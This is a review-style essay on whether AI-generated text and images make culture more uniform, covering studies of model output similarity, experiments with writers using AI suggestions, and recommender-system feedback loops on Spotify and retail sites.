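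Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's training data, which is public, for the source of the 11 words. The words were rare in the web text used to train the base model. In the data for later training, they found 78,958 stories, of which 3,053 contained at least one of the words. The share rose with each stage, from 3.0% of stories in the supervised data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Even 10.9% is far below the share in the models' own stories.

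Amplification could explain such a gap. Suppose 3% of a starting model's stories contained a lighthouse, and 59% of raters preferred a story with one to a story without. Under the formula for preference training, with β = 0.1, the share would rise to a little over half. Hamilton and Mimno's counts can't test this, because they counted only the winning story in each preference pair, not how often lighthouse stories lost. Typicality bias alone seems an awkward explanation, since the words are uncommon in the text that base models learn from. Hamilton and Mimno's own guess is that many of the training stories contain adult material or copyrighted characters, and that the model learns to avoid these and settles on what is safest.

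Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, cite the 3,053 stories as the source of the pattern, but the counts don't establish that. In their own experiment, the researchers generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. Under ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from one model's output shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. They also tested a remedy, banning the usual names in the prompt. Other names became common instead, and the share of names that real people bear fell by more than half.

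A different procedure cut matching names to 0.4%. The model wrote the story with blanks for the names and then proposed several sets of names, and a program chose among the sets using a running count of names already used. So the models can supply many names, but they have no record of the names they have given other people. An individual user can't provide that record, because it covers everybody's stories.

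### Models from different companies

*Artificial Hivemind* is the best-known argument that using different models would do little to restore variety. Jiang and her co-authors drew 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They chose 100 of these, collected 50 answers to each from each of 25 models, and compared the answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Within a single model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and the American model GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in advertisements for a phone case. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

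The same paper also tested the reward models that guide training. For 50 of the requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers. The scores of six leading reward models followed the average human rating less closely when the answers were similar in quality and when the raters disagreed. If that is a defect of the reward models, preference training would make one answer common even when people like others equally well. But part of the drop is probably a statistical effect. Any imperfect score correlates less well with ratings when the answers compared have similar ratings, and the average of 25 ratings is less precise when raters disagree strongly.

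Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers with different ideas. It accounts for much of the similarity between answers but not all of it, since the original pairs passed a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the baseline pairs. The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is hard to interpret. It would be one if the models had nothing in common and about 22 if they were indistinguishable, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out what the count would be for 25 independent writers.

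*Artificial Hivemind* reported that metaphors about time formed two groups, one around a river and one around a weaver. The reanalysis found that one image dominated even more than those groups suggest. Of 2,150 original answers that the first team shared, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which also included love, silence and food.

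Neither team compared the models with people. The river is one of the oldest images for time, so a model that favours it may have collapsed onto one answer or may only be repeating what people say. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers online but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Any new human comparison that relies on paid online work will raise similar doubts.

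Two other studies compare models with people, but on simpler tasks. In Wenger and Kenett's *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), models and people took three standard creativity tests, which asked for unusual uses of an everyday object, a chain of associations from a starting word, and ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible. The study tested 22 models and 102 people, according to Dolan's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (2026). On most tasks, a typical model did as well as the average person or slightly better. But the models' answers were significantly more alike than the people's on every task, and answers from the same company's models were even more alike.

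Wenger and Kenett then tried to make the models' answers more varied. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random each word choice is, worked at first but soon produced nonsense. Instructions to be bold and creative slightly improved individual answers, but answers from different models remained as similar as before. Wenger and Kenett attribute this similarity to companies training their models on roughly the same internet text. Their test can't isolate this cause, because all the models had also gone through post-training.

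In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) measured similarity by counting only exact matches between answers, without using embeddings. He prompted 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and to pick any English word. He ran each prompt eight times on each model. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for a tree, and "hammer" made up 95% of those for a tool. When any word was allowed, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

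For 20 of the categories, Parikh had older records of people's answers. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. Only 31% of people named an oak first when asked for trees. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. In one of the exceptions, countries, 66% of the people named the United States, where they lived, and the models almost never did. The two groups are only loosely matched, since the people were American students around 2004 who wrote long lists, of which Parikh used the first item. But the gap is wide, and it remains when each model counts only once. In the 14 categories where he could make that comparison, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

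When a model avoided the favourite, it usually gave the same second choice as other models. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments that weren't ketchup. Something similar happened with the banned names. A user who rejects the first answer will therefore probably get the same replacement as other users who reject it.

Parikh also used models with published training stages to study where the agreement comes from. The share of answers that matched the common favourite rose from 23% to 54% when OLMo 3.1 32B went through supervised fine-tuning, and barely changed afterwards. Part of that rise comes from the model learning to answer questions, so he also checked which of the popular answers each base model gave the highest probability. It was the common favourite in 56% to 68% of the categories, against 17% by chance. The shared preference seems to be in the base models already, and supervised fine-tuning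 makes it show in their answers. Word frequency doesn't explain the preference, because the favourite was the most frequent word among the models' answers in only 14 of the 96 categories.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the word "hivemind" suggests. When the answer is a word or a short list, models from different companies repeat each other far more than people do, and this result doesn't depend on using embeddings to measure similarity. For whole paragraphs and stories, there is good evidence that models share habits, such as the lighthouse, and some evidence that their texts are more alike than the request alone would make them. Nobody has measured how much of that similarity would also appear if people answered the same requests.

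Models can also produce too much variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compared how often two answers match in models and in people. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four small chat models it tested gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people from the same demographic group. On programming problems, the two Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike in structure than human programmers' solutions. This comparison somewhat overstates the models' variety, because the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be readable as code. Some of the extra variety surely comes from errors.

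Further fine-tuning on human survey answers moved the models closer to the human rate of matching answers, whether they had started above or below it. After roughly 3,000 answers, every model was within 10% of that rate. Fine-tuning on fewer answers could make a model worse. One that had started near the human rate rose to more than twice that rate before it came back down. This evidence suggests that developers can correct a narrow range if they have enough examples from the population they want the model to resemble. That population is easy to name for surveys, but for stories someone would have to decide whether it is novelists, amateurs or everyone.

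### Whether models are becoming more alike

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tried to measure how the similarity between models has changed over time. They gave the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and a test of unusual uses for ten objects to 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. They sorted the models into nine consecutive periods and, within each period, measured the distance between answers from different companies' models.

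The average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest on the test of unusual uses, and from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the open-ended requests. Patel and colleagues repeated the calculation 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period, so that companies with many models would not dominate. The distance declined every time for both sets of prompts.

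The direction of the change is thus well established for these models and prompts, but its cause is less certain. Each model answered each prompt only once. For the unusual uses, the team embedded each model's whole list as a single text without controlling for length, and some encoders rate longer texts as more alike. If newer models write longer lists or format them in the same way, that could explain part of the larger decline. The decline on ordinary requests is small, about 0.002 per period.

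Results from exact matching are more mixed. Parikh found that newer models tended to give more conventional answers than older ones from the same company, but when he compared models of similar size, the difference shrank to one that chance could easily produce. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen had moved toward the common answers over successive releases. Claude had too, until its fifth generation, when several releases moved away again. Developers can evidently change how conventional a model's answers are from one release to the next, whether or not they intend to.

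Newer models still seem to repeat themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues used the method from *Artificial Hivemind* on 15 more recent models and found that answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the earlier result.

### Poems and pictures

*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) is the largest study of a single literary form. It combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects, from romance to incarceration, and had language models write differently worded requests for each combination. Sixteen models with downloadable weights then wrote 1.1 million poems. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Two models from different companies, given the same request for a haiku about prison, opened with "Cold stone walls confine" and "Cold steel walls confine".

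Other habits were specific to one family of models. Google's Gemma 3 used "plea" in 26% to 53% of its poems, depending on model size, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". Switching models would therefore replace some of the clichés a reader sees with others.

Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because they use rare words but rely heavily on common ones. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 human poems. For ordinary words, the figures were 46% to 62%, compared with 25%. They describe the human baseline as approximate, and it probably exaggerates the gap because each model wrote many times more poems than the human collection holds. A larger collection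 contains more different words, so its top 1% includes more of them and covers more of the text. The human poems are also by published poets, who set a demanding standard.

Rare words and images still appear now and then, so a better way of choosing among outputs might be enough to make them more common. If training had erased them, developers could bring them back only with new training.

Studies of pictures are smaller, and they mostly show which images a model uses by default. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how image generators depict abstract ideas, includes three pictures each of marriage and freedom by GPT-Image-2. It reports that wedding rings and hearts recur in the marriage pictures, and open arms or released birds in the freedom pictures, while other generators found other ways to show the same ideas. Three pictures per idea is a small sample, and many human illustrators would also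 use a ring to depict marriage.

*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that Midjourney returned nearly the same picture, a woman with a bird in place of a hat, for unrelated prompts. Such defaults appeared when the prompt was ambiguous or the model didn't recognize it. Adding a style to the prompt changed the look of the picture but kept the woman and the bird. These pictures repeat a subject, whereas pooled image rewards can give pictures of any subject an oversaturated look.

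Some researchers have had one model draw a picture, another describe it, and the first draw a new picture from the description, repeating the cycle. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), each picture generally had a similarity above 0.75 to the one before it from the second round onward. This means that each series soon stops changing much, but it doesn't show that different series converge on a common picture. To show that, researchers would have to start many series from different pictures and find that the later pictures had grown more alike across series.

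An older experiment suggests that such scores can miss the loss of a picture's subject. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) started series from photographs in six categories, including elephants, trains and toilets. From the tenth round on, fewer than 40% of the pictures in the toilet series still contained a toilet, yet these series were the most stable of the six by the similarity measures, presumably because the rest of the bathroom remained. Fire hydrants disappeared in much the same way, while the other four subjects persisted better. These results show a loss of detail in a chain of copies, which is different from many users receiving the same picture.

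### From similar output to similar culture

Most of these tests use requests that few people would make. Hamilton and Mimno asked models only for a story, but a person who wants one usually mentions a child's name, a genre or a plot. They say that longer prompts led to similar behaviour, but their counts come from the bare request. *Artificial Hivemind* used requests from real users, but only single questions of between 15 and 200 characters, which leaves out any conversation in which someone rejects a draft and asks for another. The best evidence against this objection comes from *Narrative Flattening*, where the model was given most of a human story and still drifted toward its own style.

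Asking models for something unusual increases variety less than one might hope. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, on 12 topics and with 15 models. All five made the embeddings more varied. The strongest, which asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images, cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could explain. Requests for originality also seem to lead many models to the same idea of what is original. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

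Counts of output also weight all models equally, although some have hundreds of millions of users and others very few. If most people use one or two assistants, the range of those assistants' output matters far more than the agreement among 105 models. The data don't cover users, either. An output study can measure how varied a pool of texts is, which limits the aggregate diversity of what people could receive from it, but it can't measure within-person diversity or distinctiveness, which depend on who asks for what, how often, and which results they keep.

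How much similar model output makes culture more alike therefore depends on how people use it. If one published story in ten were an unedited reply to a bare request, and half of those replies had a lighthouse, about 5% of all published stories would have a lighthouse for this reason alone, and readers would notice. If authors instead used the same model only to get past a difficult paragraph, or threw away anything with a lighthouse in it, the model would have almost no effect on published stories. The effect could also be larger than this count if people who read many such stories began to write that way themselves.

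## Experiments with people who write with AI help

To find out how people use a model's output, researchers give some writers access to a model, have others write alone, and compare the results. If they assign access at random, they can attribute a difference between the groups to the AI.

### Better stories that are more alike

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom, not chosen for writing skill, to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote without AI, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then each rated about six stories before learning which writers had been offered AI.

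The novelty rating combined how novel, original and rare a story seemed. The usefulness rating covered how well the story suited young readers and how likely it was to become a published book. The table shows how the two AI groups differed from the people who wrote alone.

| Writers could request | Rated novelty | Rated usefulness | Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
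| One AI idea | +5.4% | +3.7% | +0.87 points |
| Up to five AI ideas | +8.1% | +9.0% | +0.72 points |

Access to up to five ideas raised novelty by about 0.3 points and usefulness by about 0.45 on a nine-point scale. The gains went mainly to people who had scored low on an earlier creativity test, which asked for ten words as different from each other as possible. For these writers, access to five ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%. The highest scorers gained almost nothing.

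Access to one AI idea made stories less distinctive, raising their similarity scores by less than one point out of 100. These were all short adventure stories, and the scores of the unaided ones spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range. Each person wrote only one story, so the experiment didn't measure how much one person's stories vary.

Stories can become more novel individually while also becoming more alike. Suppose ten writers each have a different plot that readers would score 5, and a model offers all ten the same plot, which readers would score 6. If they all accept, each writer has a better plot and anyone who reads just one of the stories gets a better story, but the collection goes from ten plots to one. People who read many of the stories are worse off, and so are the other writers, whose work no longer stands out. Doshi and Hauser compare this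 to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person harm the group.

The raters could not easily have noticed that drawback, because each read only a handful of stories, drawn at random from all three groups and spread over three topics. Raters who read only AI-assisted stories on one topic, such as sea adventures, might have given lower scores for novelty.

### How the model's text makes essays alike

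The writers stayed close to the ideas they received. Their stories were about 5% more similar to the AI idea they had seen than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic. The ideas must also resemble each other to explain the whole result, because writers who each stick closely to a different idea will still write different stories. This suggests that a model with more varied suggestions would do less harm.

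For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 people with experience of writing or copyediting to write essays of about 300 words on questions such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a person wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned using human feedback. Pressing a key brought up five possible continuations, and the writer could accept one, edit it or ignore them all. Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested from either model, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text in the essays written with it.

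Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. Padmakumar and He reduced each of the 300 essays to its main points and measured how much wording those points shared with other essays on the same topic. The average was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3, the base model, and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The increase with GPT-3 could easily be due to chance, though 300 essays may be too few to detect an effect that small.

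Padmakumar and He also recorded every keystroke, so they could separate the writer's words from the model's. The phrases people wrote themselves were as varied with a model as without one, and nearly all the extra repetition was in InstructGPT's text. Its five suggestions for the same point in an essay were also more alike than GPT-3's, with an average overlap of 0.20 compared with 0.11.

This result links the narrowing of models during post-training to the finished work of people who use them. It doesn't show which stage of post-training is responsible, because InstructGPT had both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

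### Whose style the writing moves toward

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) examined whether AI suggestions move two groups of writers equally toward a midpoint between their styles or make one group give up more of its style than the other. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants received short autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

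With AI suggestions, the average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. To see how far each group had moved toward the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared each country's AI users with the other country's unaided writers. Indians with AI came 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' unaided writing, while Americans with AI came 0.12 closer to the Indians'.

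These figures are weak evidence of a lean toward American style. The team didn't test whether the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 could be due to chance. Their significance tests also treated thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although all the pairs came from 118 people, so the results look more certain than they are. And the AI's text made up an average of 53% of the Indian participants' essays but 42% of the Americans', and people who accept more suggestions will move further toward whatever style those suggestions have.

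The suggestions themselves are clearer evidence. The model always suggested pizza or sushi first for food, and Christmas first for festivals. When Indian participants wrote about a public figure, its first suggestion never matched the person they ended up choosing. Most people ignored these suggestions. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI chose Christmas as their favourite festival, as did five of the 36 who wrote with it, almost the same proportion.

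The way people described their choices seems to have changed more. In one pair of essays about Diwali, the unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. The writer with AI mentioned lights, sweets, new clothes and family gatherings, which would suit many festivals. The leave emails also became less distinctive, though they contained no festivals or foods that could reveal the writer's country. A simple classifier identified the writer's country in 83% of the unaided emails but only 60% of the AI-assisted ones. Since 36 of the 65 AI users were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time.

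However, the Indians' essays used a wider vocabulary with AI than without it, making it as wide as that of the Americans' essays. AI help can therefore widen a writer's vocabulary while making the writer harder to tell apart from other people.

The model could also make Indian suggestions once the writer's text indicated an Indian setting. Its first suggestions were therefore defaults for when it lacked information, and a model that had some information about the user might have started with different ones. Agarwal and colleagues did not test such a model, and even if it suggested a more fitting festival, its description might still be just as generic.

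### The average effect and how much it varies

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with AI and people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average increase in similarity as 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of AI-assisted works would be closer to the rest of their group than the average unaided work is to its own. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the effect small, and they found that publication bias did not explain it.

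The effect was strongest when people had to come up with ideas for a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport. Taste probably matters less in such practical tasks than it does in fiction or pictures. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the analysis found no strong evidence of differences among the other three kinds of task, which were open-ended lists of ideas, writing and visual art. The analysis included very little music.

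An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), reached a much larger figure. It estimated that AI raised the rated creativity of people's work by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of their ideas by 0.86. Its search ended in May 2025, whereas de Rooij and Biskjaer included work up to early 2026. An estimate that depends this much on which studies it includes is a poor guide to any particular tool or task. One reason for the variation, as the contrast between GPT-3 and InstructGPT shows, is that the effect depends on how varied the model's suggestions are.

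Most of the 19 studies were laboratory experiments, but a few compared essays or artworks from before and after AI tools became common. The before-and-after comparisons also showed a small loss of diversity, though Dolan considers this finding tentative because there are so few of them.

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues analysed personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The words became more varied while the ideas became more alike, both within and between essays. Applicants may have changed in other ways over the same years, but the team also ran three controlled experiments in which AI use produced the same pattern.

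Raters judged the later essays to be more creative. Moon and colleagues found that the more varied vocabulary accounted for this and outweighed the loss of varied ideas, even when raters considered many essays together. These ratings suggest that polished wording can keep readers from noticing similar ideas, at least when they are asked to score essays for a study, so readers may not grow bored and push writers back toward variety. Someone who reads thousands of applications every year, or twenty novels, may react differently.

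### Paying writers to be original

Writers who gain nothing by standing out may accept the first usable suggestion. Doshi and Hauser paid no bonus for creativity, and their writers could not ask the model for changes. Jo and Raghavan varied the reward and let participants chat freely with an AI assistant in the two randomized trials of *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*.

In one trial, 200 people wrote a short story, and in the other, 400 people wrote a 100-to-125-word pitch for a digital camera. Half the people in each trial had access to the assistant and had to use it at least once. Jo and Raghavan told half the writers in each group, with and without AI, that they were competing against thousands of entries and only the most original would earn a bonus. The others could earn a bonus by meeting a standard of technical quality, however many people met it.

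Among writers who used AI, the pitches written for originality were significantly more varied than those written for quality on six of seven embedding measures. The stories mostly differed in the same direction, but by amounts that chance could explain. Even the writers paid for originality produced less varied work with the AI assistant than people did without it.

The writers paid for originality still used the assistant, but they copied less of its text. In the median pitch, 67% of the three-word sequences came from the assistant when writers were paid for originality, and 87% when they were paid for quality. Better prompting seems to have added little variety. Story writers in the originality group spent up to 50% more time composing prompts, but variety did not increase to match, so most of the gain probably came from their own editing.

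Editing also greatly reduced similarity under both rewards. Most people asked for at least one complete draft, and many of the story drafts began with a narrator who had just woken up somewhere. On average, the assistant's first full drafts scored 43% higher on the embedding measures of similarity than the versions people submitted. Measurements of unedited output therefore overstate how similar finished work will be when people have the time and a reason to revise it.

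Story writers who kept little of the assistant's text produced stories about as varied as those of people who had no AI. Keeping less text may not have caused the variety, because people chose how much to keep, and someone who already has an unusual plot in mind may have less use for a generic draft. But the result is consistent with what Padmakumar and He found when they separated the writers' own text from the model's.

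A language model that graded the pitches gave somewhat lower marks for technical quality to the writers paid for originality. Among pitches with the same mark, from 5 to 8 out of 8, those written for originality were still more varied, so worse writing doesn't explain the extra variety.

The two rewards also differed in that one group competed for scarce prizes and the other did not, so Jo and Raghavan did not isolate the wish to be original. Publishing resembles the competitive scheme in some respects. An editor who has just bought a story about a lighthouse keeper has a reason to reject the next one, and a writer who expects this will avoid the subject. But publishers also look for books that resemble last year's successes. Neither trial included an editor or a buyer, so the results can't show which pressure is stronger.

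### After the AI is gone

If the similarity comes only from the model's text, it should disappear when people go back to writing alone. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 61 students who did creative tasks every day for a week. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days, and about half used ChatGPT on the five days in between. The students did one more task alone about a month later.

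The students with ChatGPT produced better work while they had it. Once they lost access, they did no better than the others on most measures, but their ideas remained more alike. At the follow-up, the average similarity was 0.39 among former users and 0.33 among students who had never used ChatGPT in the experiment, although the two groups' scores had been almost the same on the first day. This result may not hold up, because it comes from a small group of students listing uses for a sponge.

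Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment over a much shorter interval in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*. They recruited 1,100 people for two experiments, and in this one participants thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. For the first three objects, some saw a list of ideas from GPT-4o, some saw a list of strategies for finding ideas, and some had no help. After a minute of playing the video game Snake, everyone worked alone on a new object.

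The earlier help did not make people more original, and those who had seen the strategies later produced ideas that were more alike. The strategies all followed one standard brainstorming method, so everyone in that group had practised the same procedure. A human teacher might have had the same effect by teaching the method to a whole class, but Kumar and colleagues had no such group for comparison.

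De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the similarity persists, but from only a few studies. These results seem to conflict with the evidence that people's own phrases stayed just as varied when they wrote with a model. One possible explanation is that writing a single essay is too brief to change how someone writes, while a week of repeated use is long enough to change which ideas come to mind. Padmakumar and He warn that repeated use might lead to a different result.

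The answer matters for longer-term predictions. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which people absorb the patterns of AI text and begin to write that way, and developers then train new models on the result. Unedited AI text could feed part of this loop even if nobody's own writing changed. The rest of the loop depends on lasting changes in people. The student experiment, the longest of those described here, followed its participants for only about five weeks.

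The little evidence available suggests that experience with AI does not make writers rely on it less. In both of Jo and Raghavan's trials, the people who kept more of the assistant's text also reported more experience with AI. This is only a correlation, and general familiarity with chatbots is different from years of trying to write something new with one. Writers with that kind of practice might still learn to get more distinctive work out of a model, or at least to recognize its recurring patterns and avoid them.

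## Field evidence from recommender systems

Experiments on writing with AI have followed people for a few weeks at most. Recommender systems, which choose the films, songs or products that a website shows each visitor, have personalized culture for about two decades, and companies have tested them on millions of people. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that they drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix. These systems therefore offer some evidence of how personalization affects variety across a large population.

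### How a recommender learns from choices it caused

Most recommenders rely on collaborative filtering, familiar from shop pages that show what other buyers of an item also bought. The system finds people whose past choices resemble a user's and suggests other things those people chose, so it needs no description of the items. One common version, matrix factorization, learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item. It scores a user-item pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For a user with the numbers (0.9, 0.1), an item with (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.73 and an item with (0.1, 0.8) scores 0.17.

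A recommender system's score for an item depends on the user, as in a per-user reward model. But the system estimates most of it from other people's choices, because one person's history is too short to cover a large catalogue.

The system also partly causes those choices, since people tend to pick from the top of a list. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens when a recommender treats such choices as evidence of taste alone. Each simulated user has fixed preferences and knows, on average, 98% of the value an item would have for them. The user multiplies each item's known value by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's position in the recommended list, and picks the item with the highest result.

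Suppose a reader would value a romance at 0.40 and a ghost story at 0.60, but the romance is listed first and the ghost story second. The ghost story's value is discounted for its lower position to 0.60 × 2^(−0.8), or about 0.34, so the reader takes the romance. The system records this as a sign that the reader likes romances, ranks them higher next time, and also recommends them to people with similar histories.

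Chaney and colleagues ran this process with 100 users and added ten new items at every step. They measured the overlap between two users by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. They then subtracted the overlap the same two users would have had if the system had known their true preferences. This correction matters because two people who both love ghost stories should end up with some of the same ones.

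When the system learned from users' choices only once, similar users became slightly more alike than was ideal, then drifted back to the ideal level. When it retrained after every step, the excess kept growing, and users' enjoyment of their choices did not rise to match. This happened with every recommender except a random one. Even users paired at random became more alike than their tastes warranted. A bestseller list had the strongest effect on these pairs, and a system that matched items to users by their attributes had the weakest. The users who lost the most enjoyment were generally those whose choices had moved closest to someone else's.

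Chaney and colleagues' simulation shows that the loop can make what users consume less distinctive even while everyone's underlying taste stays the same. They conclude that the loop leads people to consume a narrower range of items, but the simulation doesn't measure that. Every simulated user consumes exactly one new item per step under every system, so the number of items per person can't change. In a preliminary test, weighting the training data to correct for the system's influence reduced the similarity between users' consumption and increased enjoyment.

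*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) is a newer simulation based on the real Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people. It simulates two more years of shopping, retraining the recommender along the way, and varies how often people follow the recommender's suggestions, from never to always. Under every system tested, people who followed suggestions more often spread their purchases more evenly. All but one of the systems also concentrated total sales on fewer items.

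Whether shoppers became more alike depended on the algorithm. LightGCN, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular items, more than doubled the average overlap between shoppers. NeuMF, which predicted purchases most accurately, reduced the overlap by up to a third and was the only system that left total sales about as varied as before. A feedback loop therefore doesn't have to make people more alike if the recommender can distinguish their tastes well enough.

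The gain in each person's range is less certain. Barlacchi and colleagues measured how evenly people divided their purchases among the things they bought, not how many different things they bought. They also assumed that shoppers without recommendations would choose largely from bestsellers and their own past purchases, and almost any recommender would broaden such repetitive habits.

### Personalized podcasts on Spotify

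Holtz and colleagues analysed a two-week experiment that Spotify ran in April and May 2019 on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Everyone saw a row of ten suggestions labelled "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For about half the users, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each user's music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country.

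Personalization raised podcast streams per user by 28.90%. Among people who listened to at least one podcast, the average entropy of each person's listening across Spotify's thirteen podcast categories was 11.51% lower with the personalized list. Diversity across listeners was 5.96% higher.

The 11.51% figure is not strictly causal, because it leaves out everyone who never listened. Spotify assigned the lists at random, so the full groups were comparable. But about 6.5% of users with the personalized list tried a podcast, compared with 4.8% of the others, and the additional listeners may differ from the rest. For example, 48 of every 1,000 users might have listened with either list, with an average entropy of 0.62, and personalization might have drawn in 17 more with an average of 0.35. The average among listeners would then fall by about 11%, although nobody's range had changed.

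Holtz and colleagues tried to remove this problem by estimating the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found a fall of 11.29%. They predicted who these people were from age, gender and how long each person had held an account. Even combined with which list a person saw, these facts explain less than 1% of the variation in who listened. The adjustment therefore can't separate these people from other listeners very well, so its close agreement with the original figure is only mildly reassuring.

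A comparison of all users, which is causal, found that personalization instead raised average entropy by 21.16%. This happened because people who play no podcasts score zero, and personalization turned some of them into listeners. So whether personalization narrowed people's range depends on whether going from no podcasts to one counts as a gain in variety.

The way podcasts are categorized also makes the measured narrowing harder to interpret. Listeners who saw the popular list streamed an average of only about 1.6 podcasts each. For a person who played just one, entropy depends entirely on how many category tags the podcast has. It is 0 for a podcast with one tag and about 0.69 for a podcast with two. Some of the narrowing may therefore mean only that the personalized suggestions had fewer tags, and Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of it does.

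"The Engagement-Diversity Connection" reports a 5.96% rise in aggregate diversity, but its formula measures something closer to distinctiveness. It takes the cosine between each listener's mix of categories and the average listener's mix, subtracts it from 1, squares the result and averages over listeners. Suppose the average mix is half comedy and half news. A listener with that mix scores 0, and one who plays only comedy scores about 0.09. Four listeners therefore score higher if two play only comedy and two play only news than if all four play both equally, although their combined mix is the same. The narrowing of each person's range can therefore produce part of the rise by itself.

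The Gini coefficient is better evidence on aggregate diversity. It is 0 when all items are equally popular and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all consumption. Across the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts, it fell from 0.692 to 0.642 with personalization, which means streaming was spread more evenly among them.

This experiment tested personalization without a feedback loop. Spotify chose the suggestions in advance, never updated them, and hid the row once a user had played or followed a podcast. The differences shrank quickly after the two weeks ended, which suggests that brief exposure has little lasting effect. But Spotify gave everyone the personalized row in late May, so in the later weeks both groups had the same kind of suggestions.

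### A shop where sales became more concentrated

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found nearly the opposite in a two-week experiment on the Canadian website of a large retailer. Most of the roughly 1.1 million visitors saw no recommendations. About a tenth saw items that viewers of the same product had also viewed, and another tenth saw items that its buyers had also bought. The system retrained every three days, so here it could learn from some of the choices it had prompted.

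Both kinds of recommendation concentrated sales, and purchase-based recommendations did so more strongly. With them, the five bestselling product groups took 14.5% of purchases, compared with 10.0% when visitors saw no recommendations. Less popular products sold more in absolute terms, but they lost market share because popular products gained more.

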